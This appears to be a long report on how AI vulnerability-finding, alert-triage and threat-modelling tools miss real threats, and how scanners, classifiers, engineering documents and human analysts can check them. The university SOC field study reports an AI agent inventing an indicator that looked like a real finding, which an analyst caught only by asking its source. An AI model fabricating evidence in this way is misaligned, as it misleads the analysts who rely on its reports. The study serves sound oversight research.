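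Many serious flaws don't cause a crash. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), guidance from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, contrasts memory errors, which a crash confirms, with flaws in authorisation or business logic. If an AI agent tries to read another customer's records and fails, it can't reliably tell whether the flaw doesn't exist or the attempt was badly made. Czarniak suggests reserving intensive AI audits for important components where a test gives a clear result. This reduces false reports, but authorisation flaws, which Czarniak says are common in business software, would then get less scrutiny.

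Tests can also seem to confirm a vulnerability that doesn't exist. Czarniak warns that a malformed input may crash an unrelated process, which the agent then mistakes for success. In *Refute-or-Promote*, a test meant to show that the wolfSSL encryption library leaked a secret had instead detected a value that the test itself had calculated. Haque and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by counting a crash only if it occurred within ten lines of the suspected function.

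In *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, an opinion piece for the training organisation SANS, Sims recommends that teams separate leads, which are worth investigating, from proven findings. This keeps unproven claims from reaching developers. To avoid missing threats, teams should also keep a lead open after a test fails to confirm it, until someone has established that the test reached the code and could have detected the flaw.

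### Language models and scanners on the same flaws

The language models in the Autoware study found between 22% and 76% of the 46 known flaws, depending on the model and its instructions. CodeQL, Semgrep and the Clang Static Analyzer found none, even though the researchers had written special rules for the first two. A fourth scanner, cppcheck, found one.

The scanners' poor result partly reflects the conditions of the test. They produced 2,300 findings, but only 77 were in the 161 functions under study, while the models reported between 89 and 351 there. The known flaws were also ones that Autoware's developers fixed later. If a project already runs scanners and repairs what they report, the remaining flaws will be the ones scanners miss. Scanners would probably do better on code that nobody had scanned before.

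*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compared the two approaches on ten C# projects with 63 vulnerabilities, including hard-coded passwords and outdated components. GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 had higher recall than SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code. The study recommends using language models for broad early review and scanners for high-assurance verification. If verification means dropping whatever the scanner does not confirm, the pipeline would lose every flaw the scanner has no rule for. It is safer to add the scanner's results to the model's findings as further possible vulnerabilities.

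### Why one clean run is weak evidence

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a flaw it misses once may turn up on the next attempt. In an early measurement of this, described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) ran the same request 100 times on OpenAI's o3. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, which contained a flaw he had found by hand. The server could release a piece of memory and then use it again, which may let an attacker take control.

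The model found the flaw in eight runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false reports. These counts add up to 102, presumably because a few runs gave more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines instead, it found the flaw in one of 100 runs.

If each run finds a flaw with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.08, one run misses the flaw 92% of the time and ten runs all miss it 43% of the time. A 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once requires 36 runs, or 299 if p = 0.01.

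A clean run is therefore only weak evidence that the code has no such flaw. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the flaw is present, and that the model would never report it if it were absent. One clean run lowers the probability to about 48%, and ten lower it to about 30%. Because Heelan's result rests on eight successes, the detection rate p could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Ten runs would all miss the flaw 66% of the time if p were 4%, and 20% of the time if it were 15%.

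Repeated runs help less when a model can't find some flaws at all. If it has an 8% chance of finding each flaw per run, ten runs miss 43% of flaws. If it has a 16% chance of finding half the flaws and no chance of finding the others, the average is still 8%, but ten runs miss 59%. Only a different method will find the flaws the model can't. In *Refute-or-Promote*, a model from another company found three bugs in libfuse, a file-system library, that repeated reviews by one family of models had missed.

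Extra runs also produce more reports to check. At Heelan's rates, 36 runs would yield about three correct reports and ten false ones. Reading the false ones can still be useful, since one report from the longer test described a flaw that Heelan had not known about, now publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-37899. Some of o3's reports on the original flaw also stated that the obvious repair was insufficient, which Heelan had overlooked when he proposed it.

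Later in 2025, noperator's *slice* found the same flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5 in all ten runs. Part of the improvement came from using CodeQL to select code for the models to check. CodeQL's standard rules had missed the flaw, so noperator wrote a much broader rule, which flagged 1,722 places where the program might use released memory. Limiting the search to closely connected functions left 217. In the first run, the smaller GPT-5 mini reduced these to nine, and GPT-5 then picked only the correct one. Each run cost about $3.35.

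The test was easier than Heelan's because noperator knew which flaw the rule had to catch, and the models assessed specific suspected flaws instead of searching thousands of lines. Still, it shows that a noisy scanner and a language model can complement each other, since the scanner narrows down where the model has to look. The test leaves unclear whether any candidates that GPT-5 mini discarded were other flaws. One of the ten runs reported a second possible flaw, which noperator had not yet reviewed, and if it is real, the other nine runs missed it.

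Even a large search can miss vulnerabilities. In *Refute-or-Promote*, the more than 80 agents that agreed on a non-existent OpenSSL flaw found no vulnerability that received a CVE number. A later campaign with better-prepared agents found one, CVE-2026-34183, after another group, AISLE, had reported 12 vulnerabilities in the same library. Its methods were different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching again, but neither earlier search had shown that the code was free of vulnerabilities.

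### How filters against false reports hide real flaws

Heelan had told o3 to report nothing rather than risk a false report. He did not know whether this made a difference. Many systems include a similar instruction because false reports have become a serious burden. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the bug bounty programme for curl, a widely used download tool, closed after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

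AWS's *The state of AI for security* tested how requiring models to justify the vulnerabilities they report affects their accuracy. Its Deception Benchmark contains roughly equal amounts of vulnerable code and safe code that looks vulnerable. Twelve models judged each sample in a single pass, without tools. With direct instructions, they missed at most 5.2% of the vulnerabilities but flagged at least 41% of the safe code. When required to prove an exploit, they raised fewer false alarms but missed between 7% and 44% of the vulnerabilities. The table shows five of the models.

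| Model | Missed, direct | False alarms, direct | Missed, proof demanded | False alarms, proof demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.2% | 41.5% | 16.8% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 92.5% | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5% | 81.0% | 33.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1% | 84.2% | 44.2% | 10.2% |

These rates are worse than they would be on ordinary code, because AWS discarded samples that leading models easily got right. The low miss rates under direct instructions don't show that a model is good at finding vulnerabilities, since a model that flags nearly everything will miss very little. The benchmark does show that the same model can miss 1% or 23% of vulnerabilities, depending on what it must show before reporting one. A miss rate measured with one set of instructions therefore does not apply to another.

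Whether demanding proof is worthwhile depends on how common vulnerabilities are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pieces of code are vulnerable and GPT-5.6 Sol judges them at these rates. Demanding proof would avoid about 3,360 false alarms but miss 22 more vulnerabilities, or about 150 false alarms avoided per extra miss. If each false alarm costs $50 to review, that saves about $7,600 per extra miss, so demanding proof loses money if a missed vulnerability costs more than that.

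An AI that filters a scanner's warnings faces the same trade-off. Xiong and Zhang tested this by giving them to three agent systems that could explore the code. On the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small Java programs known to be either vulnerable or harmless, the scanners together had flagged over 92% of the harmless programs, and the best agent reduced this to 6.3%. They warn that aggressive filtering can also suppress real vulnerabilities. On more recent C and C++ code, their best system recognised 95.5% of the false warnings, with a precision of 95.5%. If that precision refers to the warnings it dismissed, about one dismissal in 22 discarded a real vulnerability.

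*Refute-or-Promote* describes a multi-stage filter for suspected flaws. Abhinav Agarwal developed it alone during a 31-day search for flaws in seven targets. One agent argues that a suspected flaw is real, and two others try to refute it. The flaw passes only if the first agent makes a plausible case and neither of the others finds a refutation grounded in the code. Two agents then argue for each remaining flaw while three more try to refute it. Those that pass again go on to a practical test and a review by another company's model. The filter rejected about 135 of 171 suspected flaws.

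One refutation is enough to reject a suspicion, so the refuters' mistakes add up. If each of the five wrongly refutes 10% of real flaws, and their errors are independent, 41% of real flaws will be lost. If they all err on the same flaws, only 10% will be lost, but none of the refuters will have disagreed with the wrong rejections.

In the only known rejection of this kind, the agents had found an integer overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, where a calculated size could exceed the largest number the program can store. The reviewers unanimously decided not to report it because they believed that triggering it required a file of at least 174 megabytes and saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver one. Agarwal overruled them and asked another agent to search for other combinations of dimensions that would cause the overflow. It found a trigger of 4.8 kilobytes, about 36,000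 times smaller, and the flaw became CVE-2026-41254.

The reviewers had seen the overflow but rejected it because of a mistaken claim about file size. The second review succeeded because it tested that claim instead of asking for another opinion on the verdict. A filter should therefore record the specific reason for each rejection so that a later reviewer can try to disprove it.

Agarwal suggests automating this step with an agent that tries to confirm a flaw after a unanimous rejection, without seeing the earlier discussion. He has not tested this, and he did not measure how many real flaws the process rejected, so it is unclear whether the lcms2 case is typical. Checking rejections would be feasible in a project of this size, because about 135 in 31 days is only four or five a day, far fewer than the thousands of alerts that a SOC dismisses.

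### A simple classifier on 178 alerts

For alerts, the second tool can be an ordinary statistical classifier. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers with eight language models on 178 alerts from a small test network, 104 from staged attacks and 74 from harmless activity. The language models received one alert at a time, without examples or surrounding evidence.

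The best classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns to separate attacks from harmless alerts by the words in each alert. The researchers trained it on four fifths of the alerts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had tested it on every alert. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Method | Attacks missed (of 104) | False alarms (of 74) |
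|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 11 | 10 |
| Olmo 3 | 4 | 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 52 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 8 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 46 | 8 |

The SVM had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 89.6% compared with 85.8% for GPT-4.5 Preview. But five of the eight language models missed fewer attacks, so the SVM was not the best choice for a SOC worried about missed threats. F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, even though their costs differ. At the $50 per review and $100,000 per missed attack assumed earlier, the SVM's 15 fewer false alarms save $750 compared with GPT-4.5 Preview, but its four extra misses cost $400,000.

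The SVM looks more useful as a second check. Rieger and colleagues do not report which attacks each method missed, but GPT-4.1 missed 31 in total and the SVM only 11, so the SVM must have flagged at least 20 of the attacks that GPT-4.1 dismissed. If a SOC escalated every alert that either one flagged, it would miss at most 11 attacks and add at most ten false alarms. With DeepSeek-Reasoner, the SVM would recover at least 35 of the 46 missed attacks, again adding at most ten false alarms. GPT-4.5 Preview missed only seven attacks, and the SVM may have missed the same seven, so the totals do not guarantee that adding the SVM would recover any.

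The SVM had an advantage it might not have elsewhere, because its training alerts came from the same network and much the same attack software as the test alerts. It could therefore learn words peculiar to that setting. The alerts also included the names and descriptions of the detection rules that raised them, and a classifier can do well just by learning which rules tend to fire during attacks, as with the two-rule shortcut in ALERT-BENCH. The language models were also older and received only a bare instruction.

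Rieger and colleagues also asked the language models to rank each alert's priority, and took the severity assigned by the detection tools as the correct answer. This is a poor test for missed threats. The tools rated 136 of the 178 alerts as low priority, so at least 62 of the 104 attack alerts must be among them. A model that recognised the importance of those attacks and ranked them higher would be marked wrong.

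Before using a simple classifier to recheck dismissals, a SOC would need to train it on its own alerts and test it on attack types left out of training, as Kisielewicz and colleagues did for web attacks. If analysts' past dismissals supply the training labels, the classifier will learn to repeat their mistakes.

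## Comparisons with engineering documents and expert analyses

A threat model covers the whole system, including equipment and connections that don't appear in any source code, so a code scanner can't check it. Engineers record these in network drawings, equipment lists and interface specifications. A reviewer can compare an AI-written threat model with these documents to look for gaps, without having to think of the missing threats first.

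### A completeness matrix for a pumping station

The reviewer first lists every component, data flow and trust boundary in the design documents. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees, such as an office network and a control network. The reviewer then records the threats the AI named for each element and investigates every element that has none.

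Suppose a water company asks an AI for a threat model of a small pumping station. A controller switches a pump on and off according to the water level in a tank. Operators set the target level from a screen, and the manufacturer can update the controller's program through a mobile-phone modem. The AI names four threats:

1. Someone alters the sensor's readings, so the pump runs dry.
2. Someone at the station replaces the controller's program.
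3. An intruder changes the target level from a screen that an operator left logged in.
4. Malware on an office computer sends the controller commands that appear to come from the screen.

| Element in the design documents | Kind | Threats the AI named |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Component | 1 |
| Pump controller | Component | 2 |
| Operators' screen | Component | 3 |
| Maintenance modem | Component | none |
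| Readings, sensor to controller | Data flow | 1 |
| Commands, screen to controller | Data flow | 3, 4 |
| Program updates, manufacturer to controller | Data flow | none |
| Office network to station network | Trust boundary | 4 |
| Internet to station network | Trust boundary | none |

All four threats are sensible, and an engineer who read only the AI's list might well approve it. The matrix has three empty cells, all for the maintenance link, which the AI left out.

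An empty cell is a reason to investigate, but there may be no threat. If the manufacturer uses one password for all its customers, anyone who learns it can reprogram the pump from anywhere, and the team adds a fifth threat. If the modem has no power except during scheduled maintenance, the risk is much smaller, but someone should confirm on site that the modem is off. Either way, the reviewer records the reason and the evidence so that a colleague can later dispute the decision.

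A row with one threat can still have gaps. The reviewer can split the last column by kind of threat, for example into false identity, altered data and loss of service. The nine rows now have 27 cells, and the AI's four threats fill only six of them. The loss of service column is empty, although a cut sensor cable would leave the controller without readings. Investigating the 21 empty cells takes much longer than investigating three, so a team with little time could start with the elements at a trust boundary.

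Even the larger matrix can miss threats that involve several elements, such as an intruder who enters through the modem and uses the controller to reach the office network. *ThreatForest*, the AI threat-modelling system, has a similar weakness because it analyses each threat separately. If one stolen account lets an attacker both copy data and gain further rights, the system models the account twice without connecting the two.

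Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, built a database that can support this kind of check on a mobile network. O-RAN is a set of specifications that lets operators combine radio equipment and control software from different manufacturers. The database links each component and interface to the threats in the official O-RAN threat model, and to published attacks, defences and known vulnerabilities. A query can then return every component or interface that has no such links.

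The official O-RAN threat model listed no threats for E1 and F1, two interfaces between the processing units of a base station, possibly because another standards body, 3GPP, defines them and they were considered out of scope. Villa and colleagues still consider them relevant to security. A team that leaves part of a threat model empty because another party is responsible for it should check that the other party has covered it.

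The database also shows which documented threats researchers have studied in experiments. The controller that adjusts the network in near real time has 77 documented threats and 25 papers, while the cloud infrastructure that hosts the network's software has 72 threats and no papers in the collection. Villa and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to access, because researchers can get open-source versions of the controller but would need a realistic deployment to study the cloud infrastructure. A lack of published attacks on a component is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

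### Stale documents and shared omissions

A matrix that compares a threat model with engineering documents has rows only for what the documents contain. If the manufacturer installed a modem after the engineers drew the pumping station, the matrix has no row for the modem and therefore no empty cell to show that the threat model omits it. An AI that read the same drawing will also leave the modem out, so its threat model will match the documents perfectly but miss the easiest way for an attacker to get in.

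*ThreatForest* is exposed to this problem because all its stages share one description of the system. It scans an application's code repository and summarises the services, data flows and login methods it finds. The later stages and the language models that grade the results all work from this summary. If the scan misses a connection, the threats to that connection will probably be missing too, and nothing in the summary will alert the graders to the gap. The developers warn that the scan may miss custom software in real production systems. An expert can correct the summary before the system generates any threats. This is the best time to add a missing modem, because every later stage will then work from the corrected summary.

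Formal specifications also contain mistakes. Villa and colleagues found eleven typographical errors in the O-RAN specifications, which the database could detect automatically because it rejected links between threats and undefined assets. This check finds contradictions within a document but would not find a component that the document never mentions.

Observed network traffic can reveal undocumented connections. Many network switches can copy their traffic to a recorder. The team records which devices communicate over several weeks, sets aside the connections shown in the drawing, and investigates the rest. If the pump controller exchanges data with an unknown internet address at night, that connection needs a row in the matrix. Recording is safer here than active scanning because some older controllers fail when they receive unexpected data.

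A short recording can miss a rarely used link. If the manufacturer connects on four random days a year, a two-week recording has about a 14% chance of including at least one of them, and a 90-day recording has about a 68% chance. If the modem is plugged directly into the controller, its traffic may never pass through the switch.

An asset inventory, a list of the equipment an organisation has, can reveal the modem even when it is not transmitting. Someone makes or updates the inventory by walking through the station and writing down every device and cable. Purchase records and phone bills can also help, since someone has to pay for the modem's SIM card. Inventories go out of date, however, with effects like those of the missing identity records in the triage simulation.

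The drawing, the traffic and the inventory are most useful together. If the traffic or the inventory shows a connection that is missing from the drawing, the team should add a row and have the AI repeat its analysis with the corrected description. If a connection in the drawing does not appear in the traffic, the team should keep its row until someone has checked the equipment, because the link may only be idle.

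Some connections will escape all three sources. In operational technology (computers that run physical equipment), a mechanical safeguard can limit the damage from a threat that nobody listed. For example, a float switch wired directly to a pump's motor can stop the pump when the tank runs dry, whatever commands the controller receives. This lowers the cost of a missed threat, C_miss in the earlier arithmetic. Even if nothing in the AI's threat model requires such a safeguard, an engineer should not remove it for that reason, because it is there partly for threats missing from the model.

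### Checks for invented threats and checks for absent ones

A reviewer can find threats the AI missed by checking its output for each item on a list that someone made without the AI. To find invented threats, the reviewer looks for evidence of each item on the AI's own list. Software can easily do this second check because the AI's list contains every item it needs to examine.

*ThreatForest* uses ordinary software to confirm that each threat has the required fields and refers to a component found in the repository. If the AI describes an attack on a database that does not exist, the software rejects the output and the AI tries again. *ThreatForest* does not describe a check that every component has at least one threat. The system does check that every attack technique has a countermeasure, but a missing countermeasure produces only a warning, not another attempt.

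The system also pauses so that an expert can judge whether the threats make sense and have the right priorities, and identify false positives and missing threats. The expert can catch omissions this way, but they have already seen the AI's list, which may influence what they think of.

In tests on seven applications, from car manufacturing to travel booking, *ThreatForest* produced exactly 12 threats each time. Such different systems are unlikely to all have 12 threats worth listing, so the number probably comes from the instructions or the model's tendencies. Some threats may be missing because the list had already reached 12. A panel of language models scored the threat descriptions on criteria that included completeness, and the average was 0.63 out of 1. But the panel had no independent list of threats to compare them with, so the score doesn't measure how many were missing.

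The same tests show that a full matrix can be misleading. The system matches each step of an attack to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. In five of the seven applications, the matches covered all 14 tactics, but the panel considered only 29% of the matches defensible. A reviewer should therefore count a cell as filled only if the threat applies to that element.

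The number of attack steps is an equally poor guide to the quality of an analysis. The developers compared their full system with a single conversation in which the same model did the whole job. The full system described an average of 240 attack steps per application, and the single conversation described 87. But the panel accepted 63% of the single conversation's technique matches. If the single conversation also matched every step to a technique, it produced about 55 defensible matches per application, compared with about 70 for the full system. Most of the full system's apparent advantage would then disappear.

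*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct measurement of omissions. The benchmark is based on the daily work of threat analysts, who read public articles about attacks and write reports for customers. Experts had labelled the articles with 1,565 attack techniques. The four models tested, two of which the researchers had trained further on security tasks, identified only 14% to 23% of them.

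Some of these failures may be labelling errors. If a model correctly identifies what the attacker did but gives it the wrong ATT&CK number, it both misses the right technique and reports a wrong one. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better.

When the same models only had to accept or reject each article, they accepted between 91% and 100% of those the experts considered worth analysing, along with many that were not. An AI that reliably recognises an important incident may still leave out most of its details, so a team needs to measure the two abilities separately.

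Chen and colleagues then tested a system that checks the models' output against outside databases and uses expert feedback. The table shows the effect on attack techniques.

| Model | Reported techniques that were correct, alone | With checks | Experts' techniques found, alone | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.9% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| o3-mini | 34.8% | 41.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
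| GPT-4o, further trained | 23.9% | 25.1% | 18.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, further trained | 17.7% | 21.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% |

For all four models, the checks reduced the share of reported techniques that were wrong, but the models also found slightly fewer of the right ones. For o3-mini, the drop was about 31 of the 1,565 techniques. This is to be expected, because the checks mainly test what a model has already written. In one example, a model gave the identifier of a software change as the fingerprint of a malicious file. VirusTotal can help expose such an error, but it can't identify a malicious file the model left out.

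### Threats that the AI ranks too low

An AI can also name a threat but rank it so low that nobody acts on it. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) counted this as a false negative. They gave four inexpensive models descriptions of 384 real vulnerabilities and asked whether attackers were already exploiting each one, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it could do, and how badly it could harm the organisation's work or people's wellbeing.

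A fixed decision tree turned the answers into one of four recommendations: "Track" (the organisation can wait), "Track*" (it should watch more closely), "Attend" (it should take some action) or "Act" (it should fix the problem immediately). The researchers compared the results with recommendations based on labels from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They repeated the test with 12 styles of prompt, three imagined organisations and three attempts per question, which gave 41,472 answers per model.

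All four models rated vulnerabilities too high more often than too low. Gemini 1.5 Flash made the most correct recommendations, about 22,200, and rated about 11,900 vulnerabilities too high, which leaves up to 7,400, or 18%, that it rated too low. Choosing the most accurate model would therefore have meant choosing the one with the most false negatives.

Some underratings do more harm than others. If a model changes "Act" to "Attend", the organisation will still do something about the vulnerability, but if it changes "Attend" to "Track*", the organisation will only watch. Both are errors of one step, and Al Haddad and colleagues also used a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. A team worried about missed threats should separately count the errors that lead the organisation to watch a vulnerability instead of addressing it.

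The models did worst at judging harm to the organisation's work and people's wellbeing. The best combination of model and prompt reached an F1 score of 0.43 on this question, compared with 0.79 on whether attackers were exploiting the vulnerability. CISA's data has no labels for harm to work and wellbeing because it depends on who uses the software, so the researchers invented a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre with high, medium and low risk. The "correct" recommendations depend on these invented organisations, so they are partly the researchers' own.

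The models received only a general description of each organisation. In a real plant, engineering documents could show whether a vulnerable controller runs a backup pump or the only pump that supplies a hospital. Until someone adds this information, a low rating is a weak reason to postpone a repair.

### When the expert list is incomplete

Comparisons with expert work assume that the experts found everything, which the O-RAN study shows can be far from true. Villa and colleagues had GPT-5 extract attacks, defences and preventive measures from 35 research papers, which took 65 minutes, compared with about 15 hours by hand. They compared GPT-5's 125 items with a list of 54 that people had compiled.

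| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| In both lists | 51 |
| Only in the human list | 3 |
| Only in GPT-5's list, directly supported by the papers | 29 |
| Only in GPT-5's list, supported but too detailed or of a different kind | 42 |
| Only in GPT-5's list, invented or irrelevant | 3 |

GPT-5 missed three of the 54 human items, or about 6%. With so few items, the underlying miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 15%. The study does not discuss these three items, so it is unclear whether they were minor defences or important attacks. The task was easier than threat modelling because every item was described in a paper given to the model.

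If the 29 directly supported items belong on the list, the two lists together contain 83 valid items, of which the people found 65% and GPT-5 found 96%. The precision of GPT-5's 125 items is 41% if only the human list counts as correct and 64% if the 29 items count too. Of the remaining 45 items, only three were plainly wrong, and most of the other 42 were fragments of a larger attack or defence already on the human list.

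Two of the study's authors made these judgements, knowing which items came from the model. Recognising a valid item is also easier than finding it in a paper. For a fairer comparison, a team could mix the items that only the AI found with those that only the experts found, hide where each came from, and ask someone else to judge them.

Other evidence also suggests that expert work has gaps. In one case reported by Chen and colleagues, the AI system pointed out that many MikroTik network devices had shipped with an administrator account with a blank password, which attackers had exploited. The analyst had read several articles about the incident without noticing this. The official O-RAN threat model gained threats after researchers demonstrated new attacks, so an AI that had named those attacks earlier would have appeared to be inventing them.

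When an expert list is incomplete, the AI's additional threats are worth investigating before anyone rejects them. But the three items that GPT-5 missed, if valid, still count as omissions no matter how many others it found.

Compilers of a reference list can check it for gaps before anyone relies on it. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, did this for a checklist used to judge SOC analysts' reports. They based its first categories on public guidelines, then read more guidelines, 13 in all, until they found nothing new. They also interviewed 15 practitioners, several of whom protect factories, and stopped because no new themes appeared after the 14th interview. One interview without a new theme is weak evidence that a 16th would have added nothing, but the method at least gives a reason for stopping.

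Two of the resulting criteria would have helped at the pumping station. They are whether a report makes good use of local knowledge, such as what each piece of equipment is for, and whether it states its assumptions. If the AI had stated its assumption that the station had no remote access, an engineer who knew about the modem could have corrected it immediately.

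## Field studies and interviews on analysts as checkers

In a working SOC, the analyst who checks an AI's analysis often starts by reading the AI's draft report, then signs it or changes it. The draft can therefore influence the analyst's judgment.

### A university SOC over fourteen months

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* studied such reviews on live alerts. Two doctoral researchers joined the university's SOC as analysts and built an AI agent that follows the routine they learned there. The agent starts from a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert. It looks up outside addresses on threat-intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine involved and traces that machine to its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It has read-only access to the SOC's systems.

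In the last four months, other analysts could choose to use the agent. The researchers offered it only to analysts their managers considered experienced, to reduce the risk that someone would overlook its mistakes. Six analysts used it on the 108 tickets in the study. They reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 closing reports (91%), but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%). The table shows how the verdicts changed, with some counts calculated from the published totals.

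| Agent's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Most of the changes were to tickets on which the agent was uncertain and the analyst was not. Of the 26 tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one detection rule, which matches the default web addresses of a Cloudflare service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. University students often run such services on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but none of the agent's tools could provide that information.

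In seven tickets, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The agent was clearly wrong in only one of them. In that ticket, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that shows visitors their own IP address. Password-stealing malware also uses such services, so the alert linked to documentation on one such program, and the agent reported that program as if it were on the computer.

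The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern, and the sender's address had a clean reputation. The analysts closed these tickets as benign because nothing had got through. Someone may still have attempted an attack, so the disagreement was partly about what "benign" means. Anyone counting missed threats would first have to define the term.

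All seven conflicts were about possible false alarms. In none of them did an analyst rescue an attack that the agent had called harmless.

### What the analysts added and caught

On 12 tickets, the agent's tools returned nothing about the device, its user or the content of the traffic, and the analyst supplied the information by hand. Empty searches like these often led to wrong dismissals in ALERT-BENCH, which had no person to look elsewhere.

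One analyst also caught the agent inventing an indicator. The alert concerned a suspicious type of web address, and the agent named a specific address of that type that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address looked just like a real finding, and the analyst discovered it was invented only by asking where it had come from. Analysts sent the agent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, but they could also read its search log, so the number of messages doesn't show how often they checked.

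The researchers changed the agent's reports to make them easier to check. The first version described search results in words, and analysts were reluctant to rely on these descriptions. One analyst repeated every search by hand. The researchers then made the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model could produce only text, so it could not generate fake screenshots. Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 afterwards. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of those 105 reports.

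A screenshot lets an analyst confirm a result without repeating the search, which protects against invented evidence. But neither a screenshot nor a log of tool calls can show whether the agent searched widely enough. A real screenshot of a clean reputation page could even make a wrong dismissal more convincing.

### Why agreement does not reveal shared misses

The analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. The records don't show whether the agent made no mistakes on these tickets or the analysts overlooked the ones it made. If two of the 38 were attacks, and an analyst who had read the draft had an even chance of noticing each one, there would be a 25% chance that the analysts missed both.

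No one reinvestigated the tickets without the draft, so there is no ground truth. The researchers acknowledge that analysts who had seen the agent's reasoning were not independent judges of its accuracy, and suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets. Vendors' published agreement rates can have the same weakness.

How much of the agent's text analysts reuse is an even poorer measure of accuracy. A report can repeat the agent's evidence correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. The similarity score was also about 50% for reports that analysts had written from scratch, because they described the same incident as the agent's text.

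Overall, the analysts lowered 34 verdicts and raised two. Since most alerts are harmless, most of the lowered verdicts were probably right. But both students and intruders can use Cloudflare tunnels, and an analyst who has closed 15 alerts about them may not look closely at the next one. On 26 tickets, the analysts also deleted doubts the agent had expressed, so a later reader would see a more confident report than the agent wrote.

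The researchers see the changed verdicts and the errors caught as signs that the analysts did not trust the agent blindly. They also note that the analysts used an unofficial tool at their own risk, and might be less careful with one that management had approved. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent on 48% of the SOC's tickets, and one said they no longer worked without it.

### Over-reliance in interviews and online discussions

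The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* came from 17 organisations and included analysts, engineers, managers and people who stage attacks to test defences. In almost all the interviews, they rated over-reliance highest among five risks of using language models in a security operations centre, mainly because it could lead to missed threats. False alarms are the main burden of conventional tools, but the practitioners worried more about misses as they handed more decisions to AI. A majority wanted the models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people.

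A few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. The interviewees blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience, persuasive wording, and feeling less responsible for a decision shared with a machine. One SOC manager said that when the tool works well, someone skips a review, then another, until the model is making decisions even though nobody decided that it should.

This habit is easy to understand because attacks are rare. In the hypothetical SOC used earlier, one dismissed alert in 950 is an attack. An analyst who rechecked 20 dismissals every working day and never overlooked anything would find a mistake about once every nine or ten weeks, and the checking would seem pointless the rest of the time.

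The study describes how many people proposed each countermeasure in words such as "most" and "many" rather than exact numbers.

| Countermeasure | Raised by | Use in practice |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks the output before it takes effect | Most | Standing practice for some |
| Rules on how staff may use AI | Most | In use, but some staff bypass them |
| More background information for the model | Most | Only one participant reported retrieving company documents automatically |
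| Reasons and sources with each answer | Many | Disputed, since a wrong answer can come with good reasons |
| A second person must approve | No figure | One SOC does this for its response plans |
| A second model checks the first | No figure | Proposed only |

The interviews collected opinions, and people who know they should check an AI's work may overstate how often they do it. The interviews also can't show whether missed threats have become more common. They do show a conflict in how SOCs plan to use AI, since some interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others expected the models to help junior analysts most.

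*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar distrust in 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit. Of 58 opinions about the reliability of language-model tools, 55 were negative, as were 41 of 47 about letting the tools act alone. Yet 18 posts praised the tools for recognising or removing false alarms. One person reported that their tool cut half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day. That figure alone does not show whether the rest included attacks.

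Checking also takes effort that can cancel the benefit. Ten Reddit posts complained about this effort, and one poster said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as handling incidents. Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were, and Reddit users may be more interested in new technology than most analysts.

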